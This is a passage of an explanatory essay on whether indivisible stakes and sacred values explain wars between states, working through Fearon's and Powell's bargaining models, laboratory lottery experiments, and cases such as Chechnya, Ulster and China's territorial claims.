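# Indivisible issues and sacred values as causes of war between states

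## Why do states fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Scholars have proposed indivisible issues and sacred values as two obstacles that could explain why states sometimes go to war instead of settling a dispute. An indivisible issue is a stake that allows only a few settlements, often all or nothing, such as who sits on a throne or which state governs a small island. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for any material benefit. The first idea belongs to a general theory of war as failed bargaining, which political scientists developed from the 1990s on. The second comes largely from psychology. Seeing what either could explain requires an account of how states would bargain without these obstacles, and that account starts from the losses that war causes.

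*Why Are There Wars?*, a chapter of an introductory textbook published by W. W. Norton, cites an estimate that wars between states in the twentieth century caused 40 million combat deaths, and that the hardships that came with them killed tens of millions more. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988 and suffered one to two million casualties, and their war ended in a stalemate. Such a war is usually explained by what the two sides wanted, in this case partly the oil fields of southern Iran. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because many states want the same things as their neighbours, and in most years very few of them are at war.

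The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He pointed out that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to agree on the final outcome beforehand and avoid those losses. This is true even for a victor who thinks the war was worth it. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the leaders from reaching such an agreement, and many familiar explanations do not. The absence of a world government, for instance, explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why a state would choose to fight despite the losses.

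Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the bargaining model of war displaced an older view, that states fought because they gained more from victory than they lost by fighting. The political scientist Cunningham calls the bargaining model the dominant theoretical approach to war since Fearon's article.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory. Let x be A's share of it, from 0 to 1, so that B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole territory. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, win or lose, and both costs are positive. Assume also that both states are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff.

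A's expected payoff from war is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or simply p − cA. A prefers any larger share to fighting. B's expected payoff is 1 − p − cB, so B prefers any settlement in which 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB. Rearranged, that condition is x < p + cB. Every settlement between

p − cA and p + cB

is therefore better than war for both sides. This interval is the bargaining range: the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of fighting, so a range exists whenever war costs anything at all. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, confirms this by adding up the least that each side would accept. The sum is 1 − (cA + cB), which is less than the whole territory, and something is left over to share.

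In Fearon's own example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to "go to war" for an even chance of winning the full $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

If A is much stronger, with an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B. The range moves up, to between $60 and $100 for A, but it is just as wide. This is why Lake and Wan hold that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is. Slantchev notes that even a side that is certain to lose keeps some leverage, because its opponent would still like to avoid the cost of winning. If A is certain to win, war is worth $80 to A, so B may get almost $20 in a settlement.

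In this simple setting, the two sides still avoid war even if one detests the present division. Suppose the odds are even again and A holds $90 to B's $10. War is worth $30 to each side, so B would rather fight than accept $10. But A would much rather hand over a bit more than $20 and keep nearly $70 than fight, so the border moves peacefully.

### Three assumptions

The result depends on three assumptions, and each of them marks a place where bargaining can go wrong.

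The states must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. In the money example, war costs each player $20. If both are certain that they will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give $80 to both. More generally, no split looks better than war to both players once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent. Fearon's point is that these estimates hide the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it. Rational leaders would realise that the two estimates cannot both be right, and that some settlement better than war must exist.

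The argument also assumes that the states do not love risk. A cautious state prefers half of the stake for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, so it has more reason to settle than a risk-neutral one. Caution therefore widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, while a preference for risk narrows that range and may eliminate it. If each player values a share of the money by its square, half of the money is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. An even chance of everything, less a war cost of 0.2, is then worth 0.3. Each player would need about 55 percent of the money for certain to be as content, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

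Finally, the stake must be divisible. If the $100 is a single banknote that nobody can change for smaller notes, and the players have nothing else to trade, a deal can give A only $0 or $100. Both amounts lie outside the range of $30 to $70, so the player who would get nothing prefers to fight.

An all-or-nothing stake leads to war in the model only if each side prefers fighting to surrender. If war costs each side $20, both need a better than 20 percent chance of winning; a weaker side would give up the banknote. *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, summarizes the condition for war as an indivisible good that is worth more than the bargaining range. The value of the stake also matters because cA and cB measure the cost of war relative to that value. If the prize is $1,000 and war still costs $20, a side with only a 3 percent chance of winning would rather fight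 than concede. Indivisibility is therefore most dangerous when both sides value the stake highly and neither is hopelessly weak.

Slantchev points out that the basic model also assumes that peace costs little. If two states must keep large armies indefinitely to make each other respect a border, a single war that removes the threat may cost less than the peace, and there may then be no deal that both prefer to war.

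### Three explanations of war

Fearon found three coherent explanations for why rational leaders would fight even though war costs more than peace: private information, commitment problems and indivisibility.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. The two sides could prevent most of the harm by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to lie. Suppose that A must make B a single offer to divide the $100, and that each is equally likely to win a war. War would cost A $20, but A does not know what it would cost B. There is a two-thirds chance that it would cost B $40, in which case B will settle for $10. Otherwise it would cost B $10, and B will fight for anything less than $40. A can demand $60 and be sure of getting it. If A demands $90 instead, it has a two-thirds chance of getting $90 and a one-third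 chance of a war worth $30 to it, for an average of $70. The larger demand is therefore better for A on average, even though it carries a one-in-three risk of a war that neither side wants. Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would say they were low in either case.

A state can struggle to convince a rival of its resolve or its military strength. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings; three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the disagreement was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence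 about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could have proved them only by revealing the plans on which its chances depended.

A commitment problem is a situation in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would later gain by breaking it. It can arise even when the two sides understand each other perfectly. The MIT slides work through a version of the model with two rounds of bargaining. Suppose there is $100 to divide in each of two years, a war costs each side $20, and A's chance of winning rises from 30 percent in the first year to 70 percent in the second. A war in the first year settles both years at once and is worth $70 + $70 − $20 = $120 to B and $40 to A. An agreement that gave B $70 in each year would be better for both, with $140 for B and $60 for A. But in the second year B could expect only $10 from a war, so A will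 offer no more than that. Even if A gives B the entire $100 in the first year, B gets only $110 in total, which is less than $120, so B attacks in the first year. In this version, war follows whenever A's chance of winning more than doubles.

Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, not because it fears a later attack. The same logic applies when the stake is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. From outside, such a dispute can seem to be about something indivisible, when the obstacle is that no one can guarantee there will be no further demands.

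The third explanation, indivisibility, has had the fewest defenders among bargaining theorists. Fearon thought it logically sound but doubted that it accounts for many wars. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the stake is indivisible, the underlying obstacle is commitment.

Bargaining theory treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who misjudge and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the losses, though he thought both were important in practice. Lake and Wan see doubts about whether decision-makers are rational as the major challenge to the theory. Sacred values raise a related doubt about whether people value everything at stake on a single scale.

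### Indivisible and sacred stakes

The difference between an indivisible stake and a sacred one is clearest when one side can offer a side-payment, which is money or some other benefit given to the side that yields on the disputed issue. Suppose that A and B each value an island at $100, that only one of them can have it, and that war is again worth $30 to each. A could take the island and pay B any sum between $30 and $70, and both would be better off than if they had fought. The payment lets them divide the value of the deal even though they can't divide the island. For this reason, *Issue Indivisibility*, a page from the online course Game Theory 101, accepts indivisibility as a cause of war in theory but not in practice.

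This remedy fails when a sacred value is at stake, because no sum is large enough. According to Scientific American, someone who feels very strongly about a principle but would compromise it in rare cases does not hold it sacred. A government that would give up a province for an extremely high price therefore does not hold the province sacred. Sacred values need not be religious; some people would not vote against their political party for any amount of money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for something material a taboo trade-off. In some experiments, offering such an exchange has made people more opposed to a deal than they were without the offer.

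Indivisibility depends on whether a stake can be usefully divided, while sacredness depends on how the people who claim it regard it, so a stake can have either property without the other. Two states may both want the only deep-water harbour on a coast for the customs revenue. There may be no useful way to split the harbour, yet either state would sell its claim at the right price. Farmland and water are easy to divide, but a community that holds its land sacred may refuse to sell any of it. A holy site that two religions claim may be both indivisible and sacred, in which case a negotiator can't count on either partition or payment to settle the dispute.

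## Can an indivisible stake by itself cause war?

Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake could in principle cause war, as with a banknote that nobody can break into smaller notes. His examples of indivisible issues were a throne and, in domestic politics, abortion, though neither fully convinced him. He doubted that states are often limited to one or two possible outcomes, because they have several ways of creating new ones.

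Money is the most obvious way to compensate a state for giving up an indivisible stake. Before the age of nationalism, European princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. In the nineteenth century the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Payment could also work alongside threats, as talk of force in the US Senate seems to have made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the war began that year anyway. The purchases show that sovereignty over land can have a price. They are weaker evidence about the hardest disputes, because France and Russia were selling distant possessions, not land that most of their people thought of as home.

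States can also link the dispute to another one, so that the side that gives up a throne gets a better border or a trade treaty. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, the rivals could take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by assigning construction contracts to families by lottery.

Such arrangements often seem out of reach. Fearon accepts that many disputes may be indivisible in effect, but he attributes this to domestic politics and other pressures on leaders rather than to the nature of the stake. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870, for example, was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon imagines the candidates taking turns, with perhaps three years for the Habsburg and one for the Hohenzollern, an idea he says doubtless occurred to nobody. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions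 that no government could have made the scheme work at home. He also argues that nationalism made territory harder to trade, as a comparison of the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War suggests.

### A lottery with the odds of war

Powell went further and argued that a deal both sides prefer to war exists even when the stake cannot be divided. Suppose states A and B dispute a city that only one can govern, and the city is worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy 20% of the city's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B.

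Now suppose they draw lots instead, with a 60 percent chance for A and 40 percent for B. Each side has the same chance of getting the city as it would in a war, but the city survives intact. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to war.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| The draw, before the result | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The draw, if A has won | 1 | 0 |
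| The draw, if B has won | 0 | 1 |
| A keeps the city and pays B 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The argument does not depend on these numbers or on how the two sides bargain. Any damaging struggle over an indivisible object gives each side some chance of getting it, and a lottery with the same chances is better for both because it avoids the damage. Fearon pointed out to Powell that this also holds for risk-seeking states, since they would still prefer the lottery to a war with the same odds.

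The loser of the draw gets nothing, but it can expect 0.32 from war if it is B and 0.48 if it is A. Either state would therefore gain by breaking the agreement if it lost, and because both can foresee this, neither has much reason to rely on the other's promise. Powell compares the draw to arbitration in a contract dispute. Arbitration saves both parties the expense of a trial, but only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. He concludes that there are two rationalist explanations of war, not three, because a dispute over an indivisible stake is really a commitment problem.

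A side-payment solves this problem, as it did in the dispute over the island. If A keeps the city, B needs more than 0.32 and A would pay up to 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, so any payment between those amounts secures peace. If B kept the city, it would have to pay A between 0.48 and 0.68.

If A paid the 0.42 all at once, B could take the money and still fight for the city. If A paid in instalments for as long as it held the city, B would lose the remaining payments by attacking, and A would risk a war by stopping them. Both sides would then have a reason to keep the bargain, at least while the balance of power stayed the same.

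Powell's argument refutes the claim that no acceptable deal exists, but the indivisibility of the stake can still matter. A and B would have no need to fight over the city if a court could enforce the draw. They would also have no need to fight if they could divide the city, even without a court. A could govern 58 percent of it and B 42 percent, and each would always have more than it could expect from a war. In this example, war requires an indivisible stake, an unenforceable draw and the lack of an acceptable payment, so the indivisible stake is part of the explanation but cannot cause the war by itself.

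In Powell's model, war can settle what a draw cannot because it eliminates the loser, who then cannot object. Few real wars eliminate the loser, and a defeated state that keeps or rebuilds its army can challenge the result much as the loser of a draw could. War therefore enforces an outcome better than a draw only to the extent that it leaves the loser too weak or too exhausted to challenge it.

Some later formal work starts from Powell's point. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, agree that a coin weighted to match the odds of war would resolve a dispute over an indivisible issue, but that neither side could trust the other to accept the result. However, slides from a 2023 course published by MIT OpenCourseWare still list indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war.

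### Coin flips in the laboratory

The odds in a draw do not have to match the odds of war exactly. A fair coin toss would be worth 0.5 to each side in the dispute over the city, just enough for A to accept it. But if A's chance of winning a war were above 62.5 percent, A would rather fight than toss a fair coin.

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, tested this idea on 180 students at an American university. The students competed in pairs for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, a laboratory currency worth four cents each. In a fight, both players spent francs to improve their chances of winning, and neither got them back. One player in each pair was stronger, so each franc that player spent had more effect. In the balanced pairs, the stronger player would win 60 percent of the time if both players spent the theoretically optimal amount of 24 francs each.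 In the unbalanced pairs, the stronger player would win 80 percent of the time if both spent the optimal 16 francs.

Some pairs could only fight. In the others, the players first chose whether to toss a fair coin for the prize, and they fought unless both agreed. The computer enforced the result, so the commitment problem was absent by design. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and the players switched roles and partners halfway through.

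The coin toss was worth 50 francs to each player. A fight was worth 4 francs to the weaker player in an unbalanced pair and 16 francs in a balanced one, so the weaker player should always have preferred the toss. The stronger player could expect 36 francs from a fight in a balanced pair, which is less than 50, but 0.8 × 100 − 16 = 64 francs in an unbalanced pair. Stronger parties refuse because a fair coin takes away the advantage they would have in a fight. In a contest of this kind, the stronger player does better by refusing once their chance of winning exceeds about 71 percent.

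The students behaved roughly as the theory implied, but the difference between unbalanced and balanced rounds was much smaller. Stronger players refused the coin in 60 percent of the unbalanced rounds and 33 percent of the balanced ones, while weaker players refused it in 6 percent and 13 percent. Pairs fought in 63 percent of the unbalanced rounds, when theory implied they always would, and in 40 percent of the balanced rounds, when theory implied they never would. Even so, the coin raised the value left after both players' spending from 54.8 to 76.1 francs in the unbalanced pairs and from 44.9 to 75.8 francs in the balanced ones.

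The researchers suggest that part of the gap came from simple mistakes and from the stronger player's weak incentive, since the right choice made a difference of only 14 francs. They did not test a weighted coin. In an unbalanced pair, a coin that favoured the stronger player by 80 to 20 would have been worth 80 francs to the stronger player and 20 to the weaker, and both would have done better than by fighting. The stronger players therefore had a reason to object to equal odds, but not to drawing lots in general.

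In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested whether people accept the result of a coin toss that nobody enforces. They put 198 students in pairs of equal strength. After the toss, the loser could accept and receive nothing, or refuse and start a fight with an expected value of 25 francs. A player who cared only about money should never have accepted. Yet losers accepted 58 percent of the time when the researchers tossed the coin automatically. When players could choose whether to see a toss, losers accepted 61 percent of the time if it was free and 78 percent if it cost each player 5 francs.

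The researchers favour the explanation that paying for the toss signalled a willingness to abide by it. But the fee also put most people off. Both players agreed to pay in only 26 percent of rounds, so pairs avoided a fight in only 20 percent of rounds when the toss cost money, compared with 54 percent when it was automatic.

These results suggest that people do not always break an agreement when they are tempted to. But the students played 30 rounds with the same partner, and someone who accepted a loss could expect to win about half of the later tosses. Their arrangement was closer to Fearon's idea of taking turns than to a single draw for a capital city, where the losing state would not get another chance.

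### Why states rarely draw lots

The lotteries that people accept tend to have someone to enforce the result or offer the loser a chance to win later. Coin tosses settle tied elections in some places, where the law enforces the result. A judge in Florida once ordered opposing lawyers to resolve a disagreement by playing rock-paper-scissors. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's played the same game for the right to sell $17.8 million worth of art, and Mafia families that lose one construction contract can hope to win the next. Two states that dispute a homeland have no higher court to enforce a result, and they may have nothing comparable to draw lots for later.

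Ancient Greece may be a partial exception. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough and colleagues treat the oracle at Delphi as, in effect, a random device that helped city-states settle disputes. They suggest that a city might have accepted an unfavourable answer because of the oracle's mystical authority and because of its own reputation with neighbours it would meet again. This is an interpretation of Greek religion, not a documented case of two cities agreeing to a lottery, and their example of a dispute between Athens and Sparta is hypothetical.

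States would also have to agree on the odds. The stronger side will reject a fair coin, as the students did. To weight the coin, the two sides must agree on who is stronger and by how much, and private information makes that as hard as in any other bargain.

Leaders may also reject a draw because of how it looks. Equality by Lot (2010), a blog about choosing by lottery, quotes the summary of a series of psychology experiments in which participants found a coin toss especially inappropriate in matters of life and death, even when they agreed that everyone should have the same chance of being saved. They also objected more to an actual coin than to the abstract principle of a random choice. The psychologists suggest that a toss seems to conflict with the idea that whoever decides should have reasons and take responsibility. A president who lost a province on a coin toss would probably find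 it hard to explain to the public, whereas one who lost it in a war could at least claim to have defended it. This problem would remain even if someone could enforce the result, and it fits Fearon's view that the obstacle often lies in domestic politics.

### Chechnya and long time horizons

Several scholars dispute that payments and lotteries make indivisibility unimportant. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, calls a territory indivisible when its claimants could not divide it and still value their shares. Her model is the biblical story of Solomon, who proposed to cut a disputed child in half. Toft studies war between a state and an ethnic minority within it, but the bargaining problem is much the same as between two states. She argues that war is likely when the minority demands independence and the state regards the land as indivisible, and that the two sides can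 make a deal if either condition is missing.

Toft answered Fearon's point about side-payments several years before Powell's article. She wrote that appealing to such payments only raises the question of why some groups accept them and others do not. Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused such offers.

Toft's main evidence is a comparison of Chechnya with Tatarstan, another largely Muslim republic of the Russian Federation. From 1991 on, both demanded greater independence from Moscow. Tatarstan moderated its demands and signed a treaty in February 1994. Chechnya held out for full independence, and Russian troops entered it that December. Toft attributes the difference to where the two peoples lived. The Tatars were scattered across Russia, while the Chechens formed a majority in their own homeland, which made independence seem feasible and legitimate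 to them. Moscow feared that if one republic left, others would follow.

Toft also compared 237 ethnic groups around the world between 1985 and 1998. As she expected, groups that formed a majority in their own region rebelled more than others. Violence was no more common in resource-rich regions, which suggests that states were not fighting mainly for material wealth. If states fight to avoid setting a precedent, those with three or more regionally concentrated groups should have the most to fear from a first secession, but Toft found no statistically significant link between having that many groups and violence.

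The Chechen case partly fits Powell's argument. The treaty with Tatarstan makes it hard to say that sovereignty within Russia was indivisible by nature, since Moscow and a republic could agree on something between full independence and full control. The fear of precedent also looks much like a commitment problem, because losing Chechnya would have harmed Moscow less if the other republics could have credibly promised not to follow. Toft's strongest point is that the Chechens refused payment. Powell can explain why they might have distrusted a Russian promise, but his model does not cover people who would refuse any payment, even one that was certain to arrive.

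A commitment problem fits the course of the Chechen war better than it fits the outbreak. In June 1995 a Chechen detachment took almost 1,600 hostages in a hospital in southern Russia and forced Moscow to halt its offensive and negotiate. Derluguian, in *Che Guevaras in Turbans*, writes that the truce lasted only until Moscow had reshuffled its generals and realised that the rebels were using the lull to rebuild. Whatever two sides are fighting about, a ceasefire is hard for one to keep if it strengthens the other.

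A third explanation is that Russia's leaders wanted the war for its political benefits at home. This could be true even if the stake was divisible and both sides could commit to a deal. According to an essay in Boston Review, Oleg Lobov, the head of Russia's Security Council, thought a quick victory in Chechnya would rescue Boris Yeltsin politically. If that motive was decisive, a better division of the stake might not have prevented the war.

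Toft later added long time horizons to her account, and argued that these and indivisible issues might together explain a non-trivial share of the violence since the end of the Cold War. A group that cares about distant generations could see the losses from a war as brief and possession of the land as permanent. In the dispute over the city, this is equivalent to assuming that war destroys very little of the value. If war destroyed only 0.02 of the value instead of 0.2, any payment to B would have to lie between 0.392 and 0.412. The two sides could easily miss such a narrow range, but it would still exist.

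Spaniel and colleagues examined patience more directly, in a model where wars take time and each side holds part of the disputed good during the fighting. They found that war becomes unavoidable only when the two sides differ in patience. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.6 but holds only a tenth of a territory during the war, and that each side loses 0.1 per period from fighting. A is patient and places 90 percent of the weight on the years after the war, so war is worth 0.54 to A. B is impatient and places only 40 percent of the weight on those years. War is worth 0.64 to B, because B holds most of the territory during the fighting. The two values add up to more than 1, the value of the whole territory, so no permanent division can satisfy both sides. If B were as patient as A, war would be worth only 0.44 to B, and a deal would be possible.

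This contradicts Toft's view that bargaining fails when both sides are patient. The paper's leading example is Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers lost their war for a separate state but ran their own courts and bank for much of the quarter century it lasted. In Chechnya, Moscow was the stronger side and the separatists controlled the territory when the war began. The model would therefore explain that war only if the Chechens were less patient than Moscow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they fought because they took a long view.

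## Why do some stakes come to be seen as indivisible?

Toft's definition of indivisible territory does not explain why the claimants would not value a share of it. Almost any piece of land can be cut in two, and states can share sovereignty over it or the income from it. The question is therefore why claimants believe that a stake must not be divided, whether or not it physically could be. Scholars have traced this belief to the nature of sacred places, the arguments that leaders use, deliberate propaganda and the psychology of loss.

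### Sacred places and ageing disputes

According to the political scientist Ron Hassner, believers see a holy place as a whole that would lose its meaning if it were divided, so partition fails. They also know exactly where it begins and ends, so negotiators cannot leave its extent vague. Side-payments fail because believers accept no substitute for the place where the sacred event happened. Hassner writes that once believers have recognised a divine presence in a place, the place has "permanent sanctity".

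The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, argues that religious rules are more flexible than claims of indivisibility suggest. During the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers despite laws meant to keep Jews out, and the soldiers wore new identity tags that read "Protestant B". From 1972 on, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over governance of Gaza in 1993 and dismantled the settlements there in 2005.

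Sosis also thinks that scholars have confused sacred spaces with sacred land. A sacred space, such as a temple or a cemetery, has built boundaries, rules about who may enter and rituals that make it holy. Sacred land, such as Jerusalem or the land of Israel, is far larger and has vague borders. People live ordinary lives on it, and it stays holy even though it contains sewage and rubbish dumps. Sosis infers that believers have both an abstract and a physical idea of the land, and that they can divide only the physical one. For example, after major festivals Jews say "Next year in Jerusalem", never "Next year in West Jerusalem", although few of them now visit the east of the city. On this view, negotiators could divide the physical land as long as the abstract ideal remained whole.

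Sosis's most vivid evidence comes from fieldwork in the Israeli town of Tzfat. Residents told him that the holy people buried there and in neighbouring Meron protected both towns from terrorism. In August 2002 a suicide bomber killed nine people on a bus at the Meron junction. When Sosis returned to ask about the attack, residents said the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders. They clearly could redraw a sacred border, but they did so to preserve a belief and gave up no land. Giving land to a rival is a harder test, and people who can shrink a sacred border can also expand it. Sosis also accepts that sacred spaces are generally indivisible. His argument may help with disputes over Jerusalem's suburbs, but it offers little for the Temple Mount.

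Hassner also argues, in *The Path to Intractability*, that territory need not be holy to be seen as indivisible. As a dispute matures, he holds, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole, its boundaries become clearer and substitutes become harder to find. An ordinary province then acquires the properties he finds in a shrine. He thinks an observer can predict how hard a young dispute will become to resolve from how people first see the territory and from the physical obstacles to expanding and settling there. Settlement plausibly matters because each new town gives the occupier more to lose by leaving.

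Hassner, by contrast, treats the end of a dispute as a random, unpredictable event that comes from outside this process. This makes his account hard to refute, since a dispute that hardens for fifty years supports it and one that suddenly ends doesn't contradict it. The better test is his forecast that disputes that began over vaguely defined and thinly settled land should have remained easier to resolve than others of the same age.

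### How leaders argued Ulster into deadlock

The political scientist Stacie Goddard doubts that attachment to land is enough to explain why people believe a territory is indivisible. In *Constructing Indivisibility*, she argues that leaders use ethnic and religious identity for their own purposes, so identity alone cannot determine whether a territory is divisible (Goddard 2009). She also criticises bargaining theorists for reducing indivisibility to something else, since she holds that it can be socially real even if it is not objectively real.

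Her own explanation is about legitimacy. A leader who claims a territory must justify the claim, and chooses the justification that wins the most useful support. Some justifications appeal to people on both sides, so each side can recognise that the other has a case. Others appeal only to one side's supporters, and a leader who relies on one of these cannot accept the rival's demand without disowning the argument that holds the coalition together. When both leaders are in this position, their claims are incompatible and the territory appears indivisible, though neither may have intended that.

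In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Goddard applies this to Ulster, the northern province of Ireland. She argues that Ulster came to be seen as indivisible through the struggle for support over Ireland's right to govern itself, and that this outcome was not inevitable.

In the 1830s, Daniel O'Connell campaigned to repeal the Act of Union of 1801, which had joined Ireland to Britain. He wanted an Irish legislature. Goddard's *Introduction* to the Irish case recounts that he also stressed that the Irish crown was "inseparably annexed to the crown of Great Britain". His argument allowed Ireland to govern itself within the Empire. The British still rejected it, and the campaign had failed by the mid-1840s.

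By 1871 a new association was lobbying for Home Rule, a milder arrangement under which Ireland would run its domestic affairs and stay in the Empire. The historian Matthew Kelly (2014) describes how many supporters, including leading activists, blurred the difference between Home Rule and outright separation. Under Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the movement after 1879, this vagueness let constitutional politicians and many revolutionaries work together. But it also gave Protestants who feared separation a reason to suspect that Home Rule was the first step towards it.

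In 1886 the prime minister, William Gladstone, introduced a bill to give Ireland its own legislature. The legislature could levy internal taxes, but it had no power over the army, the navy, foreign affairs or customs duties, and it could not endow any religion. These were modest powers, yet two ministers resigned over them. A history in the Corpus of Electronic Texts, an online archive of Irish writing, quotes a letter from the veteran Liberal John Bright telling Gladstone that the bill was "offensive to the whole Protestant population of Ireland". Ireland's political camps became more rigid from the 1880s on, with one coalition based on the Irish nation's right to rule itself and another on the right of Protestants to remain under Westminster.

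A second Irish Home Rule bill failed in 1893. A third followed in 1912, when the House of Lords could delay such a bill but no longer block it. Reid's *Democracy, Sovereignty and Unionist Political Thought during the Revolutionary Period in Ireland* examines how unionists used democratic language to justify resistance. If the people of Ireland could leave the United Kingdom by majority, then by their opponents' own principle the people of Ulster could refuse to go with them. Both sides appealed to the will of the people but disagreed about which people counted.

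A border could not easily settle the dispute over Home Rule in Ulster. History Ireland's *The search for 'statutory Ulster'* recounts attempts to define the area that Home Rule would exclude. One speaker objected that just two Ulster counties, Antrim and Londonderry, elected only Unionists, so there was no case for excluding the whole province. Any other line would put many people on what they considered the wrong side.

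Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, during its war with Irish republicans, and a civil war followed in the south. Goddard (2009), in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, attributes almost a century of conflict to the partition. She puts the toll at 3,624 dead and 40,000 injured, though these numbers are close to the usual figures for the final decades of violence alone.

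Change over time is the best evidence for Stacie Goddard's view. Northern Ireland has been largely peaceful since the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, although its people kept their religions and national loyalties. Jerusalem, her other case, has been divided before. *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009) describes how Israel and Jordan each held part of the city from 1948 to 1967. But war produced that division, so it shows that people can live in a divided Jerusalem, not that either side had accepted one.

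The geographer Stuart Elden, in *Thinking Territory Politically*, praises Goddard's case studies but finds her central claim less novel than she thinks, because hardly any theorist of territory believes that indivisibility is natural. He also faults her for neglecting boundaries. Saying that the people of Northern Ireland should decide its future assumes the border drawn in 1921, which many nationalists saw as the problem.

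The effect of the arguments themselves is also hard to isolate. Ulster Protestants would have been a permanent minority in a Dublin parliament, and they might have opposed one however Gladstone had justified it. The bill's ban on endowing a religion could reassure them only as far as they trusted later governments to uphold it. This is a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes, and it could have produced the same deadlock even if Gladstone had argued for the bill differently. A convincing test would need to compare leaders who faced the same interests but chose different justifications.

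### Making a stake indivisible on purpose

In Goddard's account, leaders create deadlock without meaning to, but Henripin (2014) argues in *Intractable Territorial Conflicts and the Strategic Social Construction of Indivisible National Homelands* that they often risk it knowingly. In the tactic he calls an indivisibility claim, a government uses schools and propaganda to convince its people that a territory is an inseparable part of the homeland. Retreating would then do the leader too much political harm at home, so the rival has to offer more.

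Henripin formalizes the argument in a game-theoretic model, but the bargaining range alone shows its logic. Suppose that states A and B have equal chances in a war that would cost each of them 0.2 of the value of a territory. Both prefer peace if A gets between 0.3 and 0.7. Now A's leader cultivates public feeling until accepting less than 0.6 would mean losing office. The range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7, and every remaining deal favors A. But if public feeling pushes A's minimum up to 0.75, no deal remains. The same happens if A's minimum stays at 0.6 but B's leader uses the tactic too and raises B's minimum to 0.5, because the two sides then need a total of 1.1. Neither leader knows exactly how much the other can concede, so the tactic is risky.

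Henripin points out that claiming a stake is indivisible can also prevent a war. State B might offer state A a 0.35 share of the stake, believing that A would settle for it, when A would in fact fight rather than accept less than 0.5. B is less likely to make this mistake if A's newspapers have spent years explaining what A's government cannot accept.

The gamble should be worth taking only in some disputes, and Henripin tests this on China after 1949. The Communist Party said that it would recover all the country's lost territories. Using fieldwork and party-controlled newspapers from 1946 to 2013, he finds that the party repeatedly stirred up feeling about Taiwan and Tibet but said remarkably little about Outer Mongolia, which it wanted just as much. Outer Mongolia was a satellite of the Soviet Union, then China's patron, and an aroused public might have pushed the party into a conflict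 it could not risk. Attachment to lost land cannot explain this difference. A simpler explanation, though, is that the party depended on Moscow and so had reason not to print complaints about it, whether or not it was thinking about bargaining ranges.

The tactic also works only if the public would really punish a concession. Zhou (2024), in *The Causes and Consequences of Territorial Nationalism*, compares territorial concessions across countries and finds a "strikingly weak" association with leaders losing office. Leaders may have avoided the concessions that would have ruined them, which would then be missing from the data. Zhou's face-to-face survey experiments in India avoid this problem. A candidate's position on Kashmir had a statistically significant effect on voters, but the effect was much smaller than those of party and religion and no larger than that of household subsidies. A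 rival who knew this would have less reason to believe a leader who claims to have no choice.

### Fear of loss when power shifts

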